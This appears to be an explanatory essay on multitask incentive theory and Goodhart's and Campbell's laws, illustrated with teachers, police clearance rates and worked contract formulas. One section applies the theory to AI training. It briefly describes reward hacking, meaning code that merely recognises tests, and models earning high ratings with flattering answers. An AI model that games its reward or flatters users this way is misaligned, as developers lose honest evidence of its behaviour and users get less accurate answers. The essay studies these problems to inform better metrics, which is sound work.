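# Multitask incentives and multi-indicator targets in human institutions, and what their record predicts for AI alignment metrics

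## What is a multitask incentive problem?

A multitask incentive problem arises when one party pays another to do work with several parts, only some of which the payer can measure. Tying pay to the measurable parts draws the worker's attention to them, and the rest of the work may suffer. Economists developed the standard formal treatment in 1991, but managers, social scientists and a central banker had already described versions of the problem in employment offices, police forces, factories and schools. Institutions have often responded by measuring more things. Companies that build AI systems now do something similar when they judge one model by many test scores.

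### The teacher and the test

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes its first example from a debate of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well, which standardised exams measure poorly. They preferred a fixed wage with no bonus.

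The school authority in this dispute is the *principal*, the party that wants work done. The teacher is the *agent*, who does the work and whose effort the principal cannot fully see. The test score is a *measure*, any number that someone uses to judge performance; public services usually call it an indicator, and AI developers call it a metric. Curiosity and good writing are *unmeasured work*, which the principal values but no measure in the scheme captures. *Incentive strength* is how much the agent's reward changes when a measure changes. A freelance writer paid per word has a strong incentive to produce words, while a staff reporter on a fixed wage has no such incentive.

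Earlier economic models mostly gave the agent a single task. In those models, a stronger incentive produces more effort, and its main drawback is that it makes the agent's income depend partly on luck. When the agent has several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a factory that pays by the piece. If nobody can easily check quality, workers may make more pieces of lower quality. If inspectors protect quality, workers may neglect the machines instead.

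The amount of harm depends on how the tasks draw on the agent's time and energy. Two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes the other harder, as when exam practice takes time away from essays. They are *complements* if effort on one makes the other easier, as when marking essays shows a teacher which grammar lesson to give next. The opponents of test-based pay were in effect claiming that tested and untested teaching are substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when tasks are substitutes, a fixed wage can be the best contract, even if a good objective measure of some of the work exists.

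The problem also depends on one person doing both tasks. If a school could assign basic skills to one teacher and higher-level thinking to another, it could pay the first based on test scores and the second a fixed salary. Many jobs are hard to split this way, and in those the employer has to choose between a weak incentive for everything and a strong incentive for part of the job.

### Effort diversion and gaming

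A teacher who drops essay writing to practise for the reading exam is engaged in *effort diversion*, a shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work. Nobody has falsified anything, and the students may well read better, in which case their higher scores are accurate. The loss is in their essay writing, which no one measures.

*Gaming* is raising a score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Giving out the answers made the scores worthless as evidence of what the students could do.

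Cheating and neglecting untested work call for different responses. Exam security and audits can catch a teacher who leaks answers, but not one who has stopped teaching essays, since that teacher has broken no rule. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described such a case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for pay based on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, which they had delivered. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that educators were still arguing over whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.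 Such coaching might teach pupils something useful, or only the test's format.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers in this field often cite two general statements about measures and treat them as one. The first is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation looked for an intermediate quantity they could manage. Each tended to choose the definition of the money supply that had, until then, shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets.

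At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart, who became chief adviser to the Bank of England, said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

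Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had applied the law more widely the year before. Strathern's sentence covers far more than Goodhart's remark, which was about a statistical relationship that policymakers tried to exploit.

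The law can operate without anyone cheating. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators of general schooling under normal teaching aimed at general competence. Under those conditions, tested and untested skills tend to rise together, so the score can indicate both. Once a teacher's pay depends on the score, the teacher has a reason to raise tested skills without raising untested ones, and the score stops being a good guide to general competence. Goodhart added that authorities, as principals, often want to show that they have met the targets they set, and may tolerate manipulation by the people they regulate to claim success.

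The second statement is Campbell's law. The more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, more than a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with independent discoveries, Campbell's first.

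Campbell's police example shows the difference between Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that they solved. Officers could game it simply by not recording complaints, but they could also bargain with suspects. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's research, Campbell described burglars caught in the act who received lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of them had not committed all of those crimes. Goodhart's law explains why the clearance rate no longer tracked detective work. Campbell's law also covers the harm to the justice system, in which courts punished some burglars less because they had confessed to more. A principal worried only about the measurement could look for a better statistic, but that would not undo the damage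 to the service itself.

Steven Kerr's management classic "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" appeared in between, in 1975. Kerr collected cases in which organisations reward one behaviour and hope for another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. He presented this largely as a mistake, often caused by a fondness for objective and visible criteria. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the problem can arise without a mistake, because a university may know that it is rewarding A and still have no reliable way to measure B. Its remaining options are to reward A less or to find some measure of B, even an imperfect one.

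### From one measure to many

Institutions have often tried to find that measure of B. Employment offices show how one measure leads to the next. In a 1956 article, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway described a public employment agency that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, the interviewers rushed their interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. The natural correction is to count placements instead, or as well. But Campbell reported that when offices rated staff on placements, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. To prevent that, a manager needs another measure, perhaps the share of placements that go to people with little schooling.

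Each measure added in this sequence is meant to cover work that was not yet measured. Peter Drucker, the management writer, had already made the general case in 1954, when he listed eight areas in which a business should set objectives, including innovation, profitability, worker attitude and public responsibility. He called for a "balanced stress on objectives" so that managers would not pursue one at the expense of the others.

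Extra measures can also close a loophole. Britain's National Health Service once agreed that no patient should wait more than two years for an operation. This was a *threshold*, a level that an organisation must reach and beyond which it gains nothing. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) reports that average waits then appeared to fall, because waits were measured from the first hospital consultation and hospitals had postponed those consultations. Patients waited as long as before, but more of the wait came before the consultation. A second measure, of the time from the family doctor's referral to the consultation, would have exposed the delay and made it harder for hospitals to improve both numbers without treating people sooner.

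Public bodies had a further reason to accumulate indicators. From the 1980s, many Western governments moved services out to semi-independent organisations and managed them by contract, an approach known as New Public Management. Politicians who no longer ran a service directly needed numbers to judge it by, and van Thiel and Leeuw argue that the fewer the indicators, the harder it is to get an accurate report. Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* (2003) lists eight purposes for which public managers measure, including evaluating an agency, setting its budget, motivating staff and learning what works, and concludes that no single measure suits them all. Part of the growth in measures therefore came from these needs rather than from efforts to prevent distortion.

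Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who introduced the balanced scorecard for companies in 1992, compared a manager to a pilot. A pilot needs to see fuel, air speed, altitude and bearing together, and a manager likewise needs to watch more than profit. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, thought the comparison left out the people being measured. In his version, tiny gremlins operate the wing flaps and the fuel flow, control what the instruments show, and fear that the pilot may replace them.

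Austin's objection rests on a distinction between two uses of measurement. Informational measurement helps a manager understand or schedule the work, and it succeeds only if people behave as they would have without it. Motivational measurement is meant to change what people do. The same figure can serve either use. A report on how far a software project has fallen behind schedule is informational when it helps a manager plan, and motivational when it decides who gets the largest raise. If Austin is right, adding measures helps a manager only while the people being measured have no stake in the results. Ridgway also doubted multiple measures, because they leave the agent to judge whether an improvement in one area is worth a loss in another.

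### How AI training raises the same question

Developers usually first train an AI model such as a chatbot to predict text, then train it further using a *reward*, a number that scores what the model produces. The model generates many answers to a task, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks whether computer code passes its tests, a second model trained to predict human ratings, or an AI judge that applies a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward, whether or not the developers wanted it. If code that merely recognises the tests scores as well as code that works, training can favour it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, the AI counterpart of gaming. A single score also leaves out much that developers care about. Users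 may rate a flattering answer above an accurate one, and a high helpfulness rating is weak evidence of whether a model will deceive people or exceed its permissions. Developers therefore use several *alignment metrics*, test scores meant to show whether a system behaves as they intend, to compare versions of a model, decide which to release and sometimes train the next one.

AI training can be described in the same terms as the teacher's case, with the developer as the principal, the model as the agent and the reward as the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the problem they share: optimising a metric can improve a system, but past some point further optimisation may do no good or do harm. Austin's distinction also applies. A deception test is informational if developers only read the results. Once they train on it or keep whichever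 version scores best, they are optimising for it, and they need a *held-out measure*, one not used for training or selection, to check whether the gains are real.

Economists explain effort diversion by an agent's limited energy and preference for pay. A model does not get tired or draw a salary, so this explanation does not automatically apply to AI training. But a training run has a finite budget and rewards only what the scores measure. A developer who adds an honesty test to a helpfulness score is doing much the same thing as the employment office that began counting placements as well as interviews, and has the same reason to ask which cases the new measure will miss.

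## How does paying for measured work weaken unmeasured work?

The model behind Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed-wage result also gives a formula for how strong a bonus should be. For the teacher from the previous section, task 1 is teaching basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and task 2 is teaching writing and reasoning, which no test measures.

### The parts of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort on task 1 is t₁, effort on task 2 is t₂, and t is the whole list. These efforts bring the principal a benefit B(t) and place a burden C(t) on the agent in tiredness, boredom and lost time. The burden rises more steeply the harder the agent works.

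The principal sees only a signal for each task, x = t + ε, which is the effort plus a random error. For a teacher, the error includes anything besides her teaching that affects test scores, such as a flu outbreak in exam week. The errors are normally distributed, and their covariance matrix, S, lists how large each error tends to be (its variance, σ²) and how much the errors move together.

Pay is linear in the signals:

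w = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

Here b is a fixed salary, and a₁ and a₂ are the pay rates, or incentive strengths, on the two measures. The number r is how much the agent dislikes risk. The agent values a risky wage at its average minus ½r times its variance. If only the first measure is paid, the deduction is ½ra₁²σ₁², so doubling the pay rate quadruples it. The principal does not mind risk.

Adding the two parties' positions together gives their joint surplus:

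B(t) − C(t) − ½r × (variance of pay)

The salary b doesn't affect the joint surplus, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal can set it just high enough for the agent to accept the job, and so gains most by choosing the pay rates that maximize the joint surplus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that linear pay is the best contract when the agent works continuously through a period and can watch the results accumulate. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the reasoning with a salesperson who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached the target, or sees that she will miss it, she has a reason to hold sales over to next month. Under a flat commission, one more sale always earns her the same amount. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, give another justification for linear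 pay, which is that managers can make their results more or less variable and could use that to exploit any bend in the pay schedule. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) compares linear pay with the ideal outcome in a multitask setting.

### How the agent responds to pay rates

One more unit of effort on task 1 earns the agent a₁. It also costs something, and economists call that extra cost the marginal cost, C₁. The agent keeps adding effort as long as the unit earns more than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. For every task that gets some effort, then,

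aᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

The tasks are connected through these marginal costs. C₁₂ is the rise in the marginal cost of task 1 when effort on task 2 goes up by one unit. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive and complements if it is negative. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort.

Suppose the school pays only for test scores, so a₂ is zero. The teacher works on writing until another minute of it would start to be a burden, which is where its marginal cost reaches zero. Then the school raises a₁, and she spends more time on basic skills. If the tasks are substitutes, this leaves her with less energy, and the last minutes of writing become a burden. She cuts them until the marginal cost is back at zero. For every unit of effort she adds to task 1, she removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units from task 2, a ratio called the rate of effort diversion.

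### The best pay rates

A principal who understands this response can work out what a higher pay rate will do. Each extra unit of effort on a task is worth Bᵢ to the principal and costs the agent aᵢ, since the agent has already set marginal cost equal to pay. The gain is therefore Bᵢ − aᵢ per unit. Against it stands the extra risk in the agent's income. Efforts respond to pay rates through the inverse of the table of cost interactions, [Cᵢⱼ], so the gains and the risk balance when

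[Cᵢⱼ]⁻¹(B′ − a) = rSa

where B′ is the list of marginal benefits B₁, B₂ and so on, and a is the list of pay rates. Rearranging gives the general rule:

a = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]S)⁻¹B′

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the power of −1 is the matrix equivalent of division. If the agent does not mind risk, or the measures contain no error, the rule reduces to a = B′, and the principal should pay the agent each task's full marginal value. If the tasks do not interact and the errors are unrelated, each rate can be set separately as aᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²). This rate falls when the agent is more averse to risk, the measure is noisier, or effort responds less to money.

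The teacher's case needs one change. A task without a measure is like a task whose measure is pure noise, with infinite variance, and its pay rate is zero. The best rate for the tested task then becomes

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the net value of one more unit of tested teaching. That unit is worth B₁ but displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of writing, each worth B₂. The denominator adjusts for risk. Its bracket, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, is how fast the marginal cost of tested teaching rises once the teacher has readjusted her other work. When the bracket is large, a higher rate produces little extra effort for the risk it creates, so the best rate is lower.

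If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the numerator shrinks. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the school should pay more for test scores than it would if the tasks did not interact. This interaction depends only on the agent's costs. A school may value basic skills more in pupils who can also write, but the formula has no term for that link between the benefits.

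The numerator does not contain σ₁², the variance of the noise in test scores, so a perfect test would not remove the problem. When schools make their exams more reliable, the denominator shrinks, but the term for displaced writing in the numerator stays the same.

### A worked example

Let the benefit be t₁ + t₂, so that a unit of either task is worth 1, and let the agent's cost be

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

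The first term makes each task more tiring the more of it the teacher does. The second makes the tasks substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. The last means she enjoys the early part of her work. With risk left out (r = 0), setting pay equal to marginal cost gives two equations, a₁ = t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 for the tested task and 0 = t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 for the untested one. Their solution is t₁ = (2 + 4a₁)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2a₁)/3.

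| Pay rate on task 1 | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Benefit to principal | Cost to agent | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −0.50 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A negative cost means that the teacher, on balance, enjoys the job. The formula gives a best rate of 1 − ½ = 0.5, which matches the table. At a rate of 1, the full value of a unit of tested teaching, writing lessons stop and the joint surplus falls back to 2.00, because the school must compensate the teacher for work she no longer enjoys. A school that looked only at test scores would still consider this a great success, because the measured result is three times what it was under a fixed wage. If the school could measure both tasks and pay a rate of 1 for each, effort would be 1.33 on both and the surplus would be 2.67.

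If writing is instead worth twice as much as basic skills, a bonus still adds tested teaching and removes half as much writing, so the gain and the loss cancel. The benefit to the school is 2 at every pay rate in the table, and the bonus only raises the teacher's cost. The surplus falls from 2.67 with no bonus to 2.50 at a rate of 0.5 and 2.00 at a rate of 1, so the best rate is zero. The test in this example is perfectly accurate, and the teacher does not mind risk.

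If writing were worth two and a half times as much, the formula would give a rate of −0.25, a fine for good test results. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a negative rate would fail if the agent could freely lower the measured result, as a teacher easily could. The best available rate would then be zero.

If the middle term in the cost has the opposite sign, teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, and the advice changes. On a fixed wage the teacher now puts 2 units into each task. The best rate rises to 1.5, above the task's own value. At that rate the teacher puts 4 units into basic skills and 3 into writing, so paying for the test improves the untested work too. A school deciding whether to pay for scores therefore needs to know the sign and size of C₁₂ in its own classrooms, which it cannot get from the theory.

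### When a fixed wage is best

In the example, the two tasks compete only partly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied the extreme case, in which the agent's cost depends only on the total time spent on both tasks, C(t₁ + t₂), so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Both then have the same marginal cost, so an agent who works on both must earn the same rate on each. If one rate is higher, all the effort goes to that task. If nobody can measure task 2, its rate is zero, so the agent will work on both only if the rate on task 1 is also zero.

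Their illustration is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can check whether he finishes on time, but she cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Call the measured effort t₁ and the unmeasured effort t₂. The owner values both, and a job done with no care is worthless to her, so her benefit B(t₁, 0) = 0. Without a bonus, the builder prefers to work T hours. Proposition 1 in the paper states that the best linear contract pays him a fixed wage.

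Under a fixed wage, the worker works T hours and has no reason to prefer one way of dividing them among tasks, so he follows the owner's wishes. She picks the best division, the job has a positive value, and the surplus is that value minus C(T).

If a contractor is paid any bonus for punctuality, however small, but nothing for care, and he finds an hour of either equally burdensome, he spends every hour on finishing fast. The job is then worth nothing to the owner, and the surplus is at most −C(T), where C(T) is the burden on the contractor of working T hours, the number he finds least burdensome.

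Penalizing punctuality would push all T hours into care. The owner could have asked for that split under a fixed wage, so the penalty gains her nothing.

The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof does depend heavily on two assumptions, that hours are fully interchangeable and that the job is worthless without care. When these are relaxed, as in the teacher's example, a weak bonus can beat a fixed wage. Holmström also describes the case in which the principal can measure quality, but only poorly. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and quality is essential, both must be paid at the same rate, and the noise in the quality measure keeps that rate low. Even when the tasks compete only partly, a small cut in the rate on a perfectly measured task is worth making. At the full rate, the last unit of measured effort adds no net value, so a small cut loses almost nothing and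 still improves quality.

Some patterns in real contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, which makes a bonus for speed safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners' frequent design changes, each of which would cancel a deadline clause, could also explain the difference. They also cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics firms, which used employed salespeople in some districts and independent representatives in others. Difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would use employees, who received fixed wages, rather than independents, who worked on commission.

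Fast food shows the same contrast. A franchisee at a chain such as McDonald's or Burger King paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. According to the theory, this is because the franchisee owns the long-term value of the store and will not run it down to raise this month's sales. These comparisons are correlations that the economists explained afterwards. They show that firms behave as if the problem were real, but not how much unmeasured work a bonus would have displaced.

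### Work that agents do without pay

A fixed wage sets every pay rate to zero, but the teacher in the example still teaches and the builder still works T hours, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. The best contract depends on this assumption when there are several tasks, but not in single-task models.

A bonus does harm only if people would otherwise do useful unmeasured work of their own accord, so people who oppose test-based pay are relying on a favourable view of teachers. If we remove the last term from the cost in the worked example, the teacher dislikes work from the first minute. On a fixed wage she does nothing, and the surplus is zero. A bonus for test scores then displaces no writing lessons, because she was never going to give any. The best rate rises from 0.5 to 1, the surplus becomes 0.5,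 and doubling the value of writing changes neither figure.

Incentives also have a minimum useful size when workers dislike doing even the first unit of a task. A pay rate too low to offset that dislike draws out no effort, so the smallest useful bonus carries a fixed amount of risk, and for some tasks that bonus is not worth paying.

Holmström notes that employees want to impress the people who decide on their promotion, and that they learn from a performance indicator what management wants. An indicator with little or no bonus attached can therefore have a surprisingly strong effect, pulling attention towards visible work much as a commission does. An organisation that abolishes bonuses but keeps publishing the numbers removes only part of the incentive.

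Since unpaid motivation matters so much, a principal might choose its agents for it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, model a manager who divides a fixed resource between profits, which the company measures well, and social impact, which it measures badly. The manager knows better than the board which use is currently productive. Strong profit pay makes him act on that knowledge, but it also tilts him towards profits. Paying him for impact ratings doesn't solve this, because he would work on the ratings. The board does better to appoint someone who cares more about impact than it does, because his bias offsets the tilt and lets the board pay strongly for profits. The 1991 model, by contrast, recommends weak incentives for all tasks when the tasks are substitutes.

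A manager with too strong a bias still destroys value, and if the board could observe everything, any bias would only reduce value. An earlier model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2016) reaches the opposite result. In it, people differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task, and employers cannot tell who cares most. Those who care most choose weaker bonuses, because a strong bonus would draw them away from work they value. The results differ because in Chaigneau and colleagues' model the manager can do too much of the unmeasured work, and profit pay holds him back. Which model fits depends on whether an organisation fears too little unmeasured work from its people or too much.

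### Measures that point the wrong way

The measures discussed so far track some of the work accurately and leave out the rest. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied a different problem, where pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. He showed that such contracts generally fall short of the ideal outcome even if the agent does not mind risk, and that the best contract depends on how closely the measure follows the objective. In his model, the agent sees circumstances that the principal cannot, and works hardest when effort raises the measure, whether or not it creates value. For example, a teacher who knows which pupils' scores will jump after a week of drill may choose them over pupils who would learn more from her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model covers this case if each circumstance counts as a separate task.

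In a simple model from Holmström, an agent has two activities, e₁ and e₂. The principal values only e₁ but pays according to the measure x = e₁ + e₂. The second activity might be manipulation of the accounts. If effort costs the agent ½(e₁² + e₂²) and the pay rate is a, the agent sets both efforts equal to a. The principal receives a and the agent's cost is a², so the surplus is a − a². It is highest at a = ½, where it is ¼, compared with ½ in the ideal case of e₁ = 1 and no manipulation. At a pay rate of 1, the agent does the ideal amount of useful work and an equal amount of useless work, and the surplus is zero. Holmström sees the same structure in the American bank Wells Fargo, where some branch managers under tight sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts raised measured sales but brought the bank almost no profit.

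Budde (2006) expresses the loss geometrically in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, based on Baker's later index. The principal's objective is represented by an arrow whose direction shows the relative value of each activity, and the measure by an arrow whose direction shows the relative effect of each activity on it. If the activities are equally hard and do not interact, and the agent is indifferent to risk, the best contract achieves a share of the ideal surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. When the arrows are at right angles, no pay rate achieves any of that surplus. In Holmström's example the angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half, matching the arithmetic above.

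The angle is no longer a reliable guide when doing one activity makes the other easier or harder. Budde keeps the objective and the measure the same but makes the two activities complements. The share then rises from one half to three quarters, because the activity with no value of its own makes the valued one easier. If the activities are instead equally strong substitutes and effort can't be negative, the share falls to one third.

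Noise can make a distorted measure better for the principal than a faithful one. Budde compares a distorted measure with one that tracks the objective exactly and has half the error variance. When the activities are complements and the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, the principal does better with the distorted measure. It responds more strongly to the agent's effort, so a lower pay rate produces the same useful work and exposes the agent to less risk.

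## Does adding another measure help?

A principal whose measure misses part of the work can add a second one. In economic theory, a new measure either helps or makes no difference if the principal sets the weight on every measure correctly. But few principals know the correct weights, and a small extension of the teacher example shows how a second bonus can then make matters worse.

### The informativeness principle

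The argument begins with Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, who studied an agent with one kind of effort, t, and a principal who pays according to an outcome, x. Both of them can also see a second signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom asked when a contract based on x and y would leave both parties better off than a contract based on x alone. His answer, which economists now call the informativeness principle, is that it does so exactly when y reveals something about effort that x does not. The signal y adds nothing if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

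f(x, y; t) = g(x, y) · h(x, t)

Effort appears only in h, and h does not contain y, so once the principal knows x, y gives no further information about how hard the agent worked.

Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The machine also has a component that he cannot affect, which may fail first. If nobody can tell which part failed, he loses pay when that component fails early. If the owner can tell, the best contract pays him more, for the same running time, when that component failed. The owner can then get the same effort at a lower cost.

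In the linear model, a small enough bonus on a new, independent measure is always worth paying, even if the measure is very noisy, because the added incentive is proportional to the bonus while the cost of the extra risk grows with its square. Suppose two exams measure the same teaching with independent errors of variance σ². If a school pays a rate a on one exam, the teacher's pay has a variance of a²σ². If it pays a/2 on each exam instead, another unit of effort earns her just as much, but the variance falls to ½a²σ². By this reasoning, even casual supervision has some value. A principal can save money by checking only after bad results, or at random.

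Holmstrom assumed that the signal costs nothing to collect, and he did not show how valuable it is. He also noted that an informative signal may not improve a contract if the principal will consider only simple contracts, such as linear pay. His proof relies on a shortcut that checks only whether the agent would gain by working slightly more or less. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces this shortcut with a condition that also covers larger changes, such as giving up on the job.

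A weaker version holds for any signal. Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of lecture notes, states that using a second measure "will always provide weakly positive value". The principal can set the weight on the new measure to zero and return to the old contract.

### Congruity between measures and goals

In Holmstrom's model, the agent makes only one kind of effort, so every informative signal helps the principal judge whether there was enough of it. When the work has several parts, the principal also needs to know whether effort is going to the right ones. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie studied this problem in 1994 and used the term "congruity" for the match between a measure and the principal's goal.

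Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, sets out the general case for an agent who does not mind risk and whose tasks do not interact. The list d shows how much each task is worth to the principal, and the table Y shows how strongly each measure responds to each task. Feltham and Xie's best weights are

s = (YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀd

where Yᵀ is the table Y with its rows and columns swapped. This is the formula that statisticians use to fit a regression line. Here it finds the weighted sum of measures that comes closest to the principal's goal. With one measure, the principal can only make the incentive stronger or weaker. With several, she can also change its direction.

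In the earlier example, an employer pays for x = e₁ + e₂, useful work plus manipulation of the accounts, and can reach a surplus of only ¼. Suppose an audit measures e₂ exactly. The employer can then pay a rate of 1 on x and deduct the same rate for any manipulation the audit finds. Manipulation earns nothing, the employee does the ideal amount of useful work, and the surplus doubles to ½. The audit helps because it corrects the first measure, even though what it measures has no value to the employer.

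If the audit contains errors, the deduction makes the employee's pay depend partly on luck. With a risk cost of rσ² = 1 on the audit, the best rates shrink to ⅔ on x and −⅓ on the audit, some manipulation continues, and the surplus is ⅓. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) analyse this trade-off between congruity and risk in *Balancing Performance Measures*. They also find that the best contract may not give a measure more weight when it becomes more sensitive to the agent's work, even if the measure matches the firm's goal perfectly. A designer therefore cannot set the weights by ranking measures by how strongly they respond to effort.

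If the principal has as many independent measures as there are tasks, she can bring about any pattern of effort she wants. Fewer measures are enough if her goal is a weighted sum of them. Budde shows that the goal is such a sum when the scorecard is balanced, meaning that no action can change one measure without also changing another measure or the goal. Kaplan and Norton worried that paying managers a weighted sum of scorecard measures would let them earn large bonuses by doing well on only a few objectives. Budde finds no theoretical support for this worry if the scorecard is balanced and the weights are the best ones.

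The first condition, that the goal is a weighted sum of the measures, is very demanding because the measures must then capture everything the principal values. Budde doubts that companies can meet this condition in their contracts. A court can check an accounting figure more easily than the result of a customer or employee survey, so some measures may have to be left out of the pay formula. If no measure on the scorecard is redundant, each one left out lowers the share of the ideal surplus that a formula can achieve.

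### Three tasks and two bonuses

To find the best weights, a principal has to know what each task is worth, how each measure responds to it and how the tasks compete for the agent's effort. Institutions often set weights by negotiation or habit instead. Budde cites a field study of a financial services company in which supervisors gave most of the weight to financial measures. An AI developer who combines several test scores into one reward is also choosing weights.

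The teacher example shows what can go wrong. Task 1 is still basic skills and task 2 is writing, but the teacher now has a third task, encouraging curiosity, which no exam can measure. Each task interferes with the others as before:

C = ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₃²) + ½(t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃) − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

The exams have no measurement error, and a unit of basic skills or writing is worth 1 to the school. The table shows the results when a unit of curiosity is worth 1 and when it is worth 4.

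| Pay rate on basic skills | Pay rate on writing | Effort on basic skills | Effort on writing | Effort on curiosity | Surplus if curiosity is worth 1 | Surplus if curiosity is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

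The school first pays a bonus of 0.5 for basic skills. The teacher puts more effort into them and halves her effort on writing and curiosity. When the school notices that writing has suffered, it introduces an essay exam and pays 0.5 for that too. Writing rises to twice its original level, and the teacher stops encouraging curiosity altogether.

If curiosity is worth no more than the other tasks, both bonuses are improvements. If it is worth 4, each bonus lowers the surplus, and the two together reduce it by a third. In both cases, the exam results show the same doubling of effort on basic skills and on writing since the school paid a fixed wage, so the school can't use them to tell which case it is in.

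The second bonus raises the surplus only if curiosity is worth less than 1.75. If curiosity is worth between 1.5 and 1.75, the second bonus improves on the basic-skills bonus alone, but the school would have done better with no bonus. In that range, a school that compared its results only with the year before would count the essay exam as a success. Whether the new measure helps therefore depends on the value of the work that remains unmeasured, which is what the school has the least evidence about.

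This is consistent with the informativeness principle. When curiosity is worth 4, the best rate on both exams is zero, and a school that paid nothing would keep its surplus of 3.75. The loss comes from the rate of 0.5 that the school attached to the essay exam. In practice, a weight of zero can be hard to achieve, because even an indicator without a bonus attracts effort.

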